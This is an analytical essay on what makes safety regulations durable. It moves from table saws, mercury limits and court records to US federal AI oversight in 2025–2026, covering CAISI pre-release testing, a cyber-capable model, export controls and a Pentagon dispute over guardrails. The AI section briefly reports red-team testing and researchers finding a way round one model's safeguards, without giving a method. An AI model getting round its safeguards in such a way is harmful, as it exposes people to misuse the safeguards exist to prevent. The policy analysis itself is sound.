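The proposal would have let a saw cut no more than 3.5 millimetres into an artificial finger. Manufacturers would have had three years to comply and could have chosen how to do so. The CPSC expected the cheapest saws to more than double in price, to $400 or more, and sales of all table saws to fall by 17% to 50%.

Hobbyists objected that they could judge the risk for themselves. Some predicted that people who could not afford the new saws would keep old ones or use more dangerous tools. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2024) warned that most small manufacturers, if not all, would leave the market. The CPSC accepted much of this but argued that the injuries cost far more than the rule would. It estimated that the injuries cost about $4 billion a year, 69% of it for pain and suffering, and that the rule would have a net benefit of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion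 a year.

Those figures are somewhat too high on the agency's own assumptions. It expected the technology to eliminate 90% of the cost of injuries but counted 100% in its final sum. Correcting this gives about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion. The guards are a larger source of doubt. The CPSC conceded that if they work as well as the 2017 study suggests, the net benefits "would not be strongly negative and could be positive", which is a much weaker case for doubling the price of a saw.

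The patent objection was harder to answer. Gass had more than 100 patents on the technology by 2016. Bosch had developed a system that pulls the blade down with a small explosive charge and leaves it undamaged. In January 2017, however, a federal trade body banned imports of the Bosch saw for infringing two SawStop patents. A rule might therefore have forced the whole industry to buy from SawStop, the company that had asked for the rule. In a letter published by the CPSC, Commissioner Peter Feldman told SawStop and its parent company that the agency had no commitment from them to license the patents on fair terms.

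The CPSC replied that two of the patents had expired and that three years would give competitors time to develop alternatives. One alternative already existed, a saw from the woodworking-machine maker Felder that senses a hand before it reaches the blade and uses magnets to drop the blade out of the way, but it costs more than $25,000. In 2024 SawStop offered to give up an important patent once a rule took effect. That would have helped, but it would not have settled what rivals had to pay for its other patents.

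### Two commissioners and a withdrawal

At the end of April 2025 the Commission had three Democrats and two Republicans. Less than two weeks later only the Republicans were left, as Keller and Heckman's *CPSC Withdraws Lithium-Ion Battery Rulemaking* (2025) reports. President Trump had removed the Democrats. A judge reinstated them in June, but in July the Supreme Court allowed the removals to stand while the case continued.

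In August the two Republicans, Feldman and Douglas Dziak, voted to withdraw the table-saw proposal along with several others. In CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti Competitive Rulemakings*, Feldman, now acting chairman, complained of rules that raise costs, restrict choice and reduce competition. The formal notice of withdrawal followed on 29 September. It gives no reason except that the Commission no longer intends to issue the rules, and any new attempt must start with a new proposal.

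Twenty-two years after the petition, the Commission still had not issued a final rule. If it had, it would have had to justify a repeal against its own findings about amputations and costs.

### A verdict that changed little

In April 2005 Carlos Osorio, who worked for a flooring contractor in Massachusetts, badly injured his left hand on a $179 Ryobi saw. He sued the manufacturer, arguing that a saw without blade-stopping technology was defective. Gass testified that he had shown the system to Ryobi in 2000 and that it would add less than $150 to the price. The jury awarded $1.5 million. It found Osorio 35% at fault, but this did not reduce the award, because the jury also found that Ryobi had breached its implied warranty that the saw was fit for use.

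Ryobi appealed, arguing that Osorio was attacking every cheap, light saw on the market. Torruella (2011) rejected this argument for the federal appeals court in *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc* because Osorio had offered a specific safer design. Massachusetts law let the jury weigh the saw's danger against that design's cost, extra weight and practical difficulty. Osorio did not have to prove that the design was worth its cost, and it did not matter that other manufacturers had not adopted it. Lawyers in such cases may argue that an industry's standards ought to be stricter, so following them is not a complete defence.

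No major toolmaker had adopted SawStop by the time of that ruling. Bosch later brought out its own system, but it is not known whether the verdict influenced that decision. The financial threat from such verdicts was fairly small. At the CPSC's low estimate of $193 a saw, fitting the technology to every small saw sold in a year would cost the industry about $100 million, as much as 66 verdicts like Osorio's. Liability may even have discouraged adoption. Osorio alleged that manufacturers held back together because once one adopted the technology, the others would be easier to sue.

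### Votes, laws and inspections

The boiler code is much stronger than the table-saw standard, probably largely because of who loses money in an accident. Boiler insurers pay for explosions and have had people on ASME's committees. The cost of a lost finger falls mainly on the user and on health or workplace insurers, who had no comparable influence over the saw standard. Formal voting rules do not explain the difference. ASME's *Rules for Construction of Power Boilers* (2008) states that its committee was balanced among the interests concerned, under procedures accredited for American National Standards, and UL's table-saw standard has the same national recognition.

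Most states also require boiler owners by law to follow the code, while the saw standard remains voluntary. Federal workplace rules require guards on saws but not blade-stopping technology. JLC's *Safer Saws* reports that a California bill to require the technology on new saws from 2015 stalled in the legislature in 2012.

Inspection widens the gap between boilers and table saws, because nobody checks each year whether a saw in a home garage still has its guard. The Power Tool Institute, the manufacturers' trade group, estimated that in 2017 only a third of medium-sized saws and a quarter of the largest ones sold had the guards that the standard had called for since 2010, compared with 80% of small saws.

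Although the standard did not require blade-stopping saws, major contractors widely do, according to ENR's *Trump Administration Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Safety Rule*, while smaller firms and hobbyists have not adopted them. A large contractor can expect some of its workers to be hurt in any given year, and it pays for their injuries through its insurance. Someone buying one saw for a garage would have to pay several times the price of an ordinary saw to prevent an injury that may never happen.

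## What the surviving requirements have in common

The boiler code never faced a serious attempt at repeal, and the blade-stopping saw never became a legal requirement. Most of the other requirements came under direct attack, and the table below shows the results. Four of the seven cases have two rows because, in each, two requirements in the same field fared differently.

| Requirement | Attack | Text | Enforcement | Practice | Anchors |
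|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbags or automatic belts | Repeal, 1981 | Back in 1984; airbags in statute since 1991 | From the 1987 model year | Airbags in new cars generally | Insurers' lawsuit, federal fleet order, later a statute |
| Mercury limits of 2012 | Withdrawal of the legal finding, 2020 | Kept | Continues | No plant known to have shut off controls | Money spent, statute, utilities |
| Mercury limits of 2024 | Exemptions, 2025; repeal, 2026 | Lost, lawsuit pending | Never began | Most plants already met the particle limit | Lawsuit by states and advocacy groups |
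| Air-conditioner standard of 2001 | Weaker standard, 2002 | Restored in 2004 | From 2006 | From 2006 | Anti-backsliding clause, lawsuit by states and advocacy groups |
| Diesel engine limits | Requests for delay, 2001 and 2002 | Kept | Penalties for late engines | Several makers on time, Caterpillar late | Consent decree, rivals that had complied |
| Original chemical accident programme | None direct | Kept | Weaker since 2025 | Part of plants' routine | Statute, matching OSHA rule, money spent |
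| Added chemical audits and safety studies | Delay, 2017; repeal, 2019; new repeal proposed, 2026 | Back since 2024 | Never began | Mostly unknown | Lawsuit by a union, states and community groups |
| Florida's wind code | None direct | Kept | Local inspectors | Stronger new houses | State law, insurers |
| Sprinklers in new houses | Removal by 46 states | Full requirement in two states | In those states and some cities | Voluntary elsewhere | Model code, small insurance discounts |
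| Boiler code | None direct | Law in nearly every state | State and insurers' inspectors | Continues | Insurers, state law, engineers' standard |
| Blade-stopping table saws | Withdrawal of the proposal, 2025 | Never required | None | Common at large contractors | Injury verdicts, too small to matter |

Three of these requirements were never directly attacked, so their survival is weak evidence of what protects them. Of the other eight, four survived: airbags, the 2012 mercury limits, the air-conditioner standard and the diesel limits. The 2024 mercury limits, the chemical additions, sprinklers and the saw proposal have so far been blocked, repealed or left without effect.

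Each of the four surviving requirements had a defender with money and some way to force a decision. A willing defender alone was not enough. The groups that successfully challenged the delay of the chemical additions in court could not prevent the later repeal. Firefighters and insurers supported sprinklers, but no test required legislators to give a reasoned explanation for their decisions.

### Separating the causes

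The two sets of mercury limits are the closest thing to a controlled experiment, because the same agency wrote both for the same plants and pollutants. Utilities defended the first set, which they had paid to meet, and many opposed the second.

However, the 2012 and 2024 limits also differed in two other ways. The court ruling that kept power plants on the EPA's list protected the 2012 limits but not the later tightening. The 2012 limits also removed far more pollution, so the 2024 limits were easier to attack as too costly. This comparison is good evidence that an industry's position depends on its financial interests, but it can't show that those interests alone would have saved the 2012 limits.

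Comparing the 2017 additions with each other is more useful than comparing them with the original chemical programme, which had every advantage at once. The additions came from the same rule and faced the same administration. The EPA kept the yearly planning with emergency services, which was already in force, and dropped the audits and safety studies, which were not. But planning was also cheap, so the comparison cannot show that time in force made the difference.

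The effect of a statute is easiest to isolate in the air-conditioner case, where neither sunk costs nor industry support helped the requirement survive. The anti-backsliding clause held because its wording was specific and somebody sued.

Age by itself seems to count for little. Congress let the chemical security programme expire after almost 17 years.

Age matters more because it gives firms time to spend money, so the timing of elections matters too. Plants had to meet the 2012 mercury limits while the president who had issued them was still in office. For six other requirements, the main deadline fell after the White House had changed parties. The airbag rule, the air-conditioner standard and the diesel limits survived, each with help from a court. The 2017 chemical audits and the 2024 mercury limits did not survive, and a decision on the 2024 chemical additions is pending.

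The Biden administration tried to solve part of this problem by finishing its rules early. Revesz (2025), who led the effort as head of the White House office that reviews regulations, describes it in *New Challenges for Federal Regulations*. The office finished reviewing 47 significant final rules in March 2024, compared with 13 in March 2020 and 14 in March 2016. Agencies also wrote more careful severability clauses, which ask a court that strikes down one part of a rule to leave the rest standing. Neither early completion nor these clauses could protect a rule with a 2027 deadline from ordinary repeal.

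### Slow procedure and the decision to invest

A firm is more likely to spend money complying with a rule if it expects the rule to last. Legal scholars usually treat the years an agency needs to make or change a rule as a problem, which they call ossification. Nielson (2017), in *Sticky Regulations*, argues that the delay also has a benefit. Officials generally cannot bind their successors, but if the successors need years to repeal a rule, firms can count on it for that long. An investment that needs a decade of steady returns looks much worse if the next administration can quickly end the regulatory scheme it depends on. Nielson concludes that an agency cannot have both long-term trustworthiness and short-term flexibility.

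But slow repeal encourages firms to invest only if the repeal takes longer than the time they have to comply. In the case of the chemical additions, the EPA repealed the 2017 audit requirement before plants had to begin the audits, so a plant that waited spent nothing on them and broke no rule.

Repeal may also be getting easier. Experts across the political spectrum told Government Executive (2026) that the second Trump administration had exaggerated its success at cutting rules but had changed the traditional ways of making and repealing them. If firms come to expect quick repeals, Nielson's reasoning suggests they will put off spending money to comply with new rules. But the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump slashed rulemaking in 2025. The hard part starts in 2026* reports only limited results from attempts to eliminate rules without public comment.

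The political scientist Eric Patashnik asked a similar question about laws in *Reforms at Risk* (2008), using case studies to follow major federal reforms after Congress passed them. He found that reforms lasted when they broke up the coalitions that had opposed them and led people to make investments that depended on the new arrangement. Airline deregulation in 1978 did both. It abolished the agency that had controlled fares, and airlines rebuilt their route networks to use their new freedom. The tax reform of 1986 closed many loopholes but left the lobbies for tax breaks intact, and Congress soon began adding new breaks. Patashnik's cases are mostly reforms that took privileges away from organised groups, so they don't closely match safety rules, but investment plays much the same role in both.

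*After Enactment* (2010), a statistical study by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, followed federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003. It found that programmes were more likely to end or shrink when the partisan make-up of Congress had moved away from that of the Congress that created them. Spending programmes regularly need new money and most rules do not, so the finding applies more to a rule's enforcement than to its text. Inspectors' salaries also need regular funding, which is one reason a rule can remain in force after inspections have stopped.

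### The court record

The first Trump administration lost most of the lawsuits over its regulatory changes. *Tired of Winning* (Davis Noll, 2021) counted 278 challenges to actions by executive agencies that had reached some resolution by 20 January 2021. The government won 65 of them, or 23%. Of the 79 that concerned deregulation, it won 13, or 16%. Brookings' *Examining some of Trump's deregulation efforts* gives a win rate of 22%, from 58 wins and 200 losses, based on a public tracker run by the Institute for Policy Integrity, where Davis Noll was litigation director. Brookings' *Trump's deregulatory efforts keep losing in court* puts the government's usual win rate at 69%, the average across eleven studies.

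The method of counting explains little of the gap. Davis Noll counted a case as a loss if the agency withdrew its action after a lawsuit, which earlier studies did not do, but leaving those cases out raises the administration's win rate only to 26%. She excluded executive orders, repeals by Congress and cases that courts dismissed without deciding whether the agency had obeyed the law. The administration did better before judges appointed by Republican presidents, though still much worse than the historical norm. It lost most often because an agency had gone beyond the powers that Congress gave it, which supports the view that a requirement's basis in statute is important.

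The 69% benchmark is probably too high for important rules. *Analyzing Major Rules in the Courts*, by Dimenstein, Goodson and Szeto, covers all 1,870 "major" rules, broadly those with large economic effects, issued from 1996 to the end of Trump's first term. Courts had ruled on 320 of them and fully upheld 49% of those. The rate was 63% for the Clinton administration's rules and 31% for Trump's. Trump's record was still unusually poor on this measure, but the gap is smaller. Only about a fifth of major rules faced a lawsuit, but 76% of the EPA's did.

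An administration can also lose in court and still get much of what it wanted. The first of the two Brookings studies examined 37 Obama-era rules that the Trump administration had targeted, most of them prominent or disputed. By January 2021, the administration had fully succeeded in removing or altering 27 of them and partly succeeded with seven. For example, a court struck down Trump's replacement for the Clean Power Plan on his last full day in office, but the original plan did not come back into force. Many other cases were still pending, and the Biden administration then began reversing the changes itself.

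No comparable count of deregulation cases exists for Trump's second term. *In First Year, Trump Lost Most Cases But Often Won Appeals* (Bayles, 2026) reviewed more than 400 lawsuits and found that the administration had lost nearly twice as often as it won, but did better when it appealed. *Trump Policy Lawsuits Top 1,000 as Courts Block Actions in Many Cases* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Just Security's tracker had passed 1,000 lawsuits by November 2026, and that challengers had obtained at least temporary relief in 66% of the cases with a ruling. Both counts cover many kinds of policy, and the 66% includes temporary orders, which are not final losses for the administration.

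Courts may protect environmental rules less reliably than before. Inside Climate News' *Trump 2.0 Environmental Case Scorecard* points out that Trump's appointees hold 28% of federal judgeships and favour doctrines that limit regulators. But the administration has relied more on bold legal arguments than on technical ones. Legal Planet's *Environmental Rollbacks* (2025) considers this a disadvantage for the administration, since courts still defer to agencies on technical facts but no longer on the meaning of statutes.

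### The endangerment finding

In 2009 the EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This endangerment finding was the basis for federal limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles and supported later climate rules. The D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2012, and the first Trump administration left it in place. Dan Farber wrote in Legal Planet in 2023 that the administration did so because a rollback "would never have been upheld in the courts".

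President Trump announced the repeal of the finding on 12 February 2026 (Beamer, 2026, *Trump’s Regulatory Rollbacks Fueled “Unprecedented” Wave of Climate Litigation*). The EPA removed its greenhouse-gas limits for vehicles at the same time. It argued mainly that the Clean Air Act does not allow it to regulate vehicle emissions to address global climate change.

The first lawsuit reached the D.C. Circuit on 18 February, and dozens of challengers joined over the following weeks. In April the court set dates for preliminary motions but declined to schedule the main arguments (Menton 2026, *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*). In June, health and environmental groups also sued over the procedure the EPA had followed (Chemnick 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*).

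On 29 July about 20 states, several large cities and environmental groups asked the court to pause the main case for 30 days so that the EPA could redo part of its analysis. Menton (2026) quotes their complaint that the final rule rested on data and methods the EPA had not disclosed before (*D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*). The disputed analysis supported a secondary argument, that limiting vehicle emissions would be futile. In mid-August, six months after the first lawsuit, the court still had not set a schedule for the main arguments, as Watts Up With That? complained in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026).

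Menton, who opposes the finding, suspects that the delay is meant to keep the case open until a new president can restore the finding in 2029. The challengers would have good reason to want that, because if the Supreme Court agreed that the EPA lacks the power to regulate these emissions, no later administration could bring the finding back without Congress. But the repeal stays in force while they wait.

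Farber may still be right about the courts, but his forecast failed because it assumed that officials would not attempt a repeal they expected to lose. Unlike the 2012 mercury limits, the finding did not itself require anyone to install anything, though the support of a statute, a favourable precedent and determined defenders made it look about as safe. When the EPA withdrew its similar finding about mercury, the limits that utilities had paid to meet stayed in force. That difference would have justified a less confident forecast in 2023, though it is much easier to see now.

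### Fuel-economy fines of zero

Congress can also leave a requirement in place but remove the penalty for violating it. Federal fuel-economy standards set an average that each carmaker's new vehicles must reach. A company that fell short and had no credits to cover the gap paid a fine for each tenth of a mile per gallon of shortfall, multiplied by the number of vehicles. The first Trump administration tried to cancel an increase in that fine. Davis Noll notes that the Second Circuit blocked the attempt in 2020 because NHTSA had reversed the increase after the deadline Congress set.

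In July 2025 Congress set the fine at zero as part of a tax and spending law, and NHTSA applied the change back to the 2022 model year. At the earlier rate of $17 per car for each tenth of a mile per gallon, a company that sold a million cars that missed the standard by two miles per gallon would have owed $340 million. It now owes nothing, although it is still breaking the law.

The 2025 law therefore left only the text of the standards in place. Cars will not suddenly burn more fuel, because many buyers care about fuel costs and carmakers have already designed their current engines. But a company that misses the standard no longer has a financial reason to buy credits from a rival that beats it, and the more cars it sells, the more it saves. In December 2025 the administration proposed lowering the standards as well.

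### Cheap, popular or never attacked

Whether a requirement survives seems to depend on the costs still to come. Low overall cost does not explain survival well, since the expensive mercury limits of 2012 stayed, while the much cheaper chemical audits have faced repeal twice.

Popularity is a better explanation. Public anger ended the interlock, and by the late 1990s public support helped airbags survive the news that they had killed children. But the requirements for air-conditioner ratings and diesel injection timing also survived, though few people had any opinion about them. Popularity seems to matter most when ordinary people notice the requirement and Congress is willing to act. A requirement's popularity also changes, as it did for airbags.

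Many requirements may last because nobody seriously attacks them, and this explanation is harder to rule out. The White House claimed 646 deregulatory actions by the end of October 2025, but Rutgers Bloustein School's *Trump's Actions to Slash Red Tape Fall Short of Early Promises* describes them as fairly minor, with a few notable exceptions. Officials may leave a rule alone because it is well protected or because they have other priorities. The endangerment finding looked protected throughout Trump's first term, but was challenged in his second because officials had become more willing to attack it.

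### When a durable rule is wrong

Whatever makes a rule durable can preserve bad rules as well as good ones. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows enough about its harm, but expensive to change once the harm is clear, because people have built so much around it. Similarly, an agency knows least about a rule's effects when it writes the rule, and the spending that later makes the rule durable happens whether or not the rule works.

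A requirement's survival is poor evidence that it does any good, because a company that has paid to comply would want its rivals to pay too even if the equipment were useless. Requirements that are hard to remove can also frustrate voters who elected a government to change the rules.

This objection is stronger when a mistake is harder to correct. NHTSA could allow gentler airbags without dropping the requirement, a judge can modify a consent decree, and engineers regularly revise the boiler code. Mistakes under the appliance clause are much harder to correct. A legislature can reduce the risk by writing the duty into statute and leaving the technical details to an agency, but a hostile agency can then use those details to weaken the duty.

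Weak anchors have a cost too, because they can prevent anyone from learning whether a rule works, as happened with the chemical audits.

Deregulation can become just as hard to reverse, especially when Congress cancels a rule under the Congressional Review Act. Organised groups with money for lawsuits also defend repeals. In *The U.S. Chamber is Working Tirelessly to Defend the Trump Administration’s Deregulatory Initiatives*, Joseffer (2026) describes how the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, is defending Trump's repeals in court so that they "endure beyond political shifts".

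## Federal AI testing and purchasing rules after the 2025 revocation

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 supported four technical practices for AI safety. Developers of the largest models had to report on their training and safety tests. A government institute tested new models before release. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, promoted a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. Federal agencies had to test and monitor the AI they used. All four practices lost the order's support when President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, so what happened to them afterward can show what else sustained them.

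Only the first fifteen months or so after the 2025 revocation are a clean test of which safety requirements survive deregulation. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic previewed a model that was unusually good at finding ways to break into software, and the administration, which had resisted AI oversight, began to want some.

### The reporting duty and the risk framework

The revocation immediately ended developers' duty to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, how they protected finished models from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously. The duty had applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold that probably no model had reached when Biden signed the order.

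The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which allows but does not require a president to demand information from industry. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Trump took office, so he could end the reporting requirement by revoking the order.

The Trump administration kept NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, though in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. NIST had published the framework in January 2023, nine months before the order, at the request of Congress, and nobody outside government has to follow it. Its survival is weak evidence that anyone uses it, because a government can leave a voluntary document in place even if nobody does.

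### The rules for agencies' own AI

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for federal agencies by memo. Its director under Biden, Shalanda Young, issued the first full set for AI in memo M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024). The memo gave agencies until December 2024 to adopt a list of minimum practices or stop using the AI concerned.

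That memo outlasted the executive order by about ten weeks. On 3 April 2025, Trump's OMB director, Russell Vought, replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). He told agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" but kept much of the list.

| Provision | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | AI that affects safety or rights | A single "high-impact" category |
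| Deadline | 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year | 3 April 2026 |
| Testing before use | In realistic conditions; the agency should not use AI that fails to show its benefits | Required, with a plan for reducing risks |
| Impact assessment | Purpose, data and risks; benefits must meaningfully outweigh risks | Purpose, data, costs and effects on rights; an official signs to accept the risk |
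| Independent review | By officials who did not develop the system | The same |
| Monitoring | Ongoing, with human review and new tests at least once a year | Ongoing, with periodic testing and human review "where feasible" |
| Human oversight | For decisions with significant effects, with a fail-safe if people cannot step in at once | "Suitable" oversight, with a fail-safe when practicable |
| People affected | Notice of adverse decisions, human review, and an opt-out where practicable | Human review and appeal when appropriate |
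| Discrimination | Agencies test for disparities between groups and correct them | Agencies record data on protected groups and plans to prevent unlawful discrimination |
| Waivers | Written decision by the agency's chief AI officer | Almost the same wording |
| Pilot projects | Encouraged as a last stage of testing | Exempt if small, short and certified |

The engineering practices survived better than the protections for people affected by AI decisions. Suppose a housing agency uses AI to rank applicants. The 2024 memo required the agency to test the system, check whether it was less accurate for some groups, and tell rejected applicants that AI had contributed to the decision. The 2025 memo still requires the agency to test and monitor the system and offer an appeal where appropriate, but it does not require the agency to tell applicants that AI was involved, and applicants who don't know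 this are less likely to appeal.

Both memos let an agency waive a required practice if following it would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency in a hurry could read that phrase broadly, but it must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and normally publish a summary.

The administration was hostile to the executive order but kept many of the memo's controls, partly because it could not simply withdraw the memo. Vought cites the AI in Government Act of 2020, which required OMB to issue such guidance and requires agencies to publish compliance plans every two years until 2036. He also cites the Advancing American AI Act, which requires agencies to list their uses of AI, and Executive Order 13960, on trustworthy AI in government. Trump signed that order in December 2020, so the administration could treat these controls as its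 own policy.

The statutes protect the existence of the guidance much more than its contents. OMB wrote both memos under the same two acts, but the second has no opt-out, no duty to notify people and no annual retest. A future OMB could probably cut more requirements and still claim to have followed the law.

Agencies that missed the first deadline in effect received another sixteen months, and it is not clear how many met the new one in April 2026. Agencies document their own compliance and report it to OMB in periodic reviews, in their annual lists or on request. They must publish summaries of waivers and of decisions that a use presumed to be high-impact is not high-impact, but the memo does not require them to publish test results or impact assessments. It also creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by an untested system could not sue simply because the agency had ignored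 the memo. Neither memo applies its minimum practices to intelligence agencies or to AI in national security systems.

### The testing institute under a new name

Revoking the order did not abolish the AI Safety Institute, because the Commerce Department had set it up inside NIST by its own decision. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before and after release. In June 2025 the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus to national security and industry standards.

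CAISI kept both agreements but renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It added agreements with those three companies in May 2026. The new agreements provide for evaluations before release and "targeted research", according to the official announcement reprinted in OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that developers may hand over versions with some or all safeguards removed. This matters because a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests can look less capable than it is.

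CAISI also evaluates models from companies with which it has announced no agreement. It tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at its release. GLM-5.2's overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

The first two agreements lasted through 2025 without a statute, court order or penalty to enforce them, most likely because both sides found them useful. Developers got help from government specialists in testing for dangers such as cyberattacks, and officials learned early what the models could do. Voluntary testing also gave opponents of regulation little to object to. But the department that renamed the institute could also close it or let the agreements lapse, which is why bills in Congress would establish CAISI in law.

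### A model that could hack, and a new order

Anthropic's April 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find complicated weaknesses in software and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic said the model had found thousands, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* recalls that some officials began to talk of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new medicines. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Trump backed away from a planned order in May because of concerns about regulation. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409. Both the May draft and the final text stopped well short of an "FDA for AI".

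Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials first develop a classified set of tests for a model's cyber abilities and decide what score makes it a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and the security of sensitive government systems, decides which models qualify. A developer may ask whether a model it is building will be covered. If it will be, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government then choose those partners together, so that defenders of important systems can use the model early.

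The 30 days end when the partners get access, which may be well before the public release. The developer can decline to take part at any step.

Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls the order a notable departure for an administration that had revoked Biden's order. A month before the new order, CAISI had signed three agreements on evaluating frontier models before release. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, overlooks these agreements in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), which describes the order as the administration's first direct engagement with such evaluations. The order puts the NSA in charge of designating models and gives NIST, CAISI's parent, only a consulting role in designing the process. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* had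 already pointed out that nobody had defined how CAISI's agreements would fit with a separate framework.

In some ways the new order is narrower than the one Trump revoked. Coverage depends entirely on a model's cyber abilities, so the order would not cover a model that could help design a biological weapon but was only average at hacking. It does not require reporting of training runs, and it states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

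Officials finished the framework by the early August deadline but did not say when testing would begin, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The companies at a White House meeting agreed to it, as Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports, but smaller developers did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. The White House had still not published the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

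Keeping the tests secret is reasonable because detailed hacking benchmarks could help attackers measure and improve their own tools, but this reason does not apply to the rest of the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classifies the benchmarks but not the framework, which officials chose to withhold. Customers and smaller rivals therefore cannot check whether the government treats developers alike, and outsiders might not find out if officials stopped testing.

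### Ten days later, a licence

The ban on licensing limits only what that section of the order authorises, so it doesn't stop agencies from using other laws. The Commerce Department used one on 12 June.

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5, for selected partners working on cyber defence, had fewer. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

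According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on rules against helping foreign military intelligence. The law firm considers both uses novel. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights (the numbers that training produces) or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may not have had that power already. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the letter cancelled.

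Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If this account is accurate, the case for switching off the model was weak, but it comes from the company that lost access to its own product for over two weeks.

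Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed, but said this kind of government access should not become "the long-term default", according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. According to the same newsletter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on future releases.

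These events make the August framework less voluntary in practice. Developers can still decline to give early access, but they have seen the government stop a rival's product three days after launch. The threat would be weaker if a court ruled that export law does not cover remote use of a model.

### The government as a buyer of AI

The federal order for Ford Tempos with airbags showed how a government can preserve a safety feature by buying it. OMB's 2024 memo took a similar but more modest approach, encouraging agencies that bought generative AI to require safeguards and red-team test results in their contracts. The 2025 memo omits the advice on red-team results but still encourages agencies to test what they buy and record its known limits. Both memos only made recommendations on these points, so contracts may have changed less than the memos' wording did.

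In December 2025, following an order Trump had signed that July against "woke AI", OMB told agencies to require in their contracts that language models be truthful and ideologically neutral. To show this, vendors have to supply documents such as model cards, which describe how a developer built and tested a model. Biden's OMB had recommended that agencies obtain the same kind of document to judge safety. Agencies may therefore keep collecting these documents under either party, even as officials look for different things in them.

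A buyer can also demand fewer safeguards. In early 2026 the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article, reports that the company would not supply a version without the guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred the department and its partners from using the company's products.

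Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against the company, finding that they were probably retaliation for its public stance. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend a parallel designation made under a different statute while it considered the case.

The Defense Department had a serious argument that elected governments decide how armed forces may act within the law, and that a supplier takes away part of that decision when it writes its own limits into a weapon or an intelligence tool. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that the law did not yet adequately address AI surveillance. Whichever side is right, the dispute weakens the case for relying on government purchasing to keep safety requirements in place. The Defense Department punished Anthropic for keeping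 its safeguards, and by June the Commerce Department was restricting the company's models because it thought other safeguards were too easy to bypass.

If the department had only refused to buy from Anthropic, the company would have lost one customer. The designation was a much stronger threat because it also affected contractors that did business with the department. Anthropic still kept its limits, which was easier because most of its income came from other customers. A smaller company that depended on military contracts might have given in.

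### Anchors or a new danger

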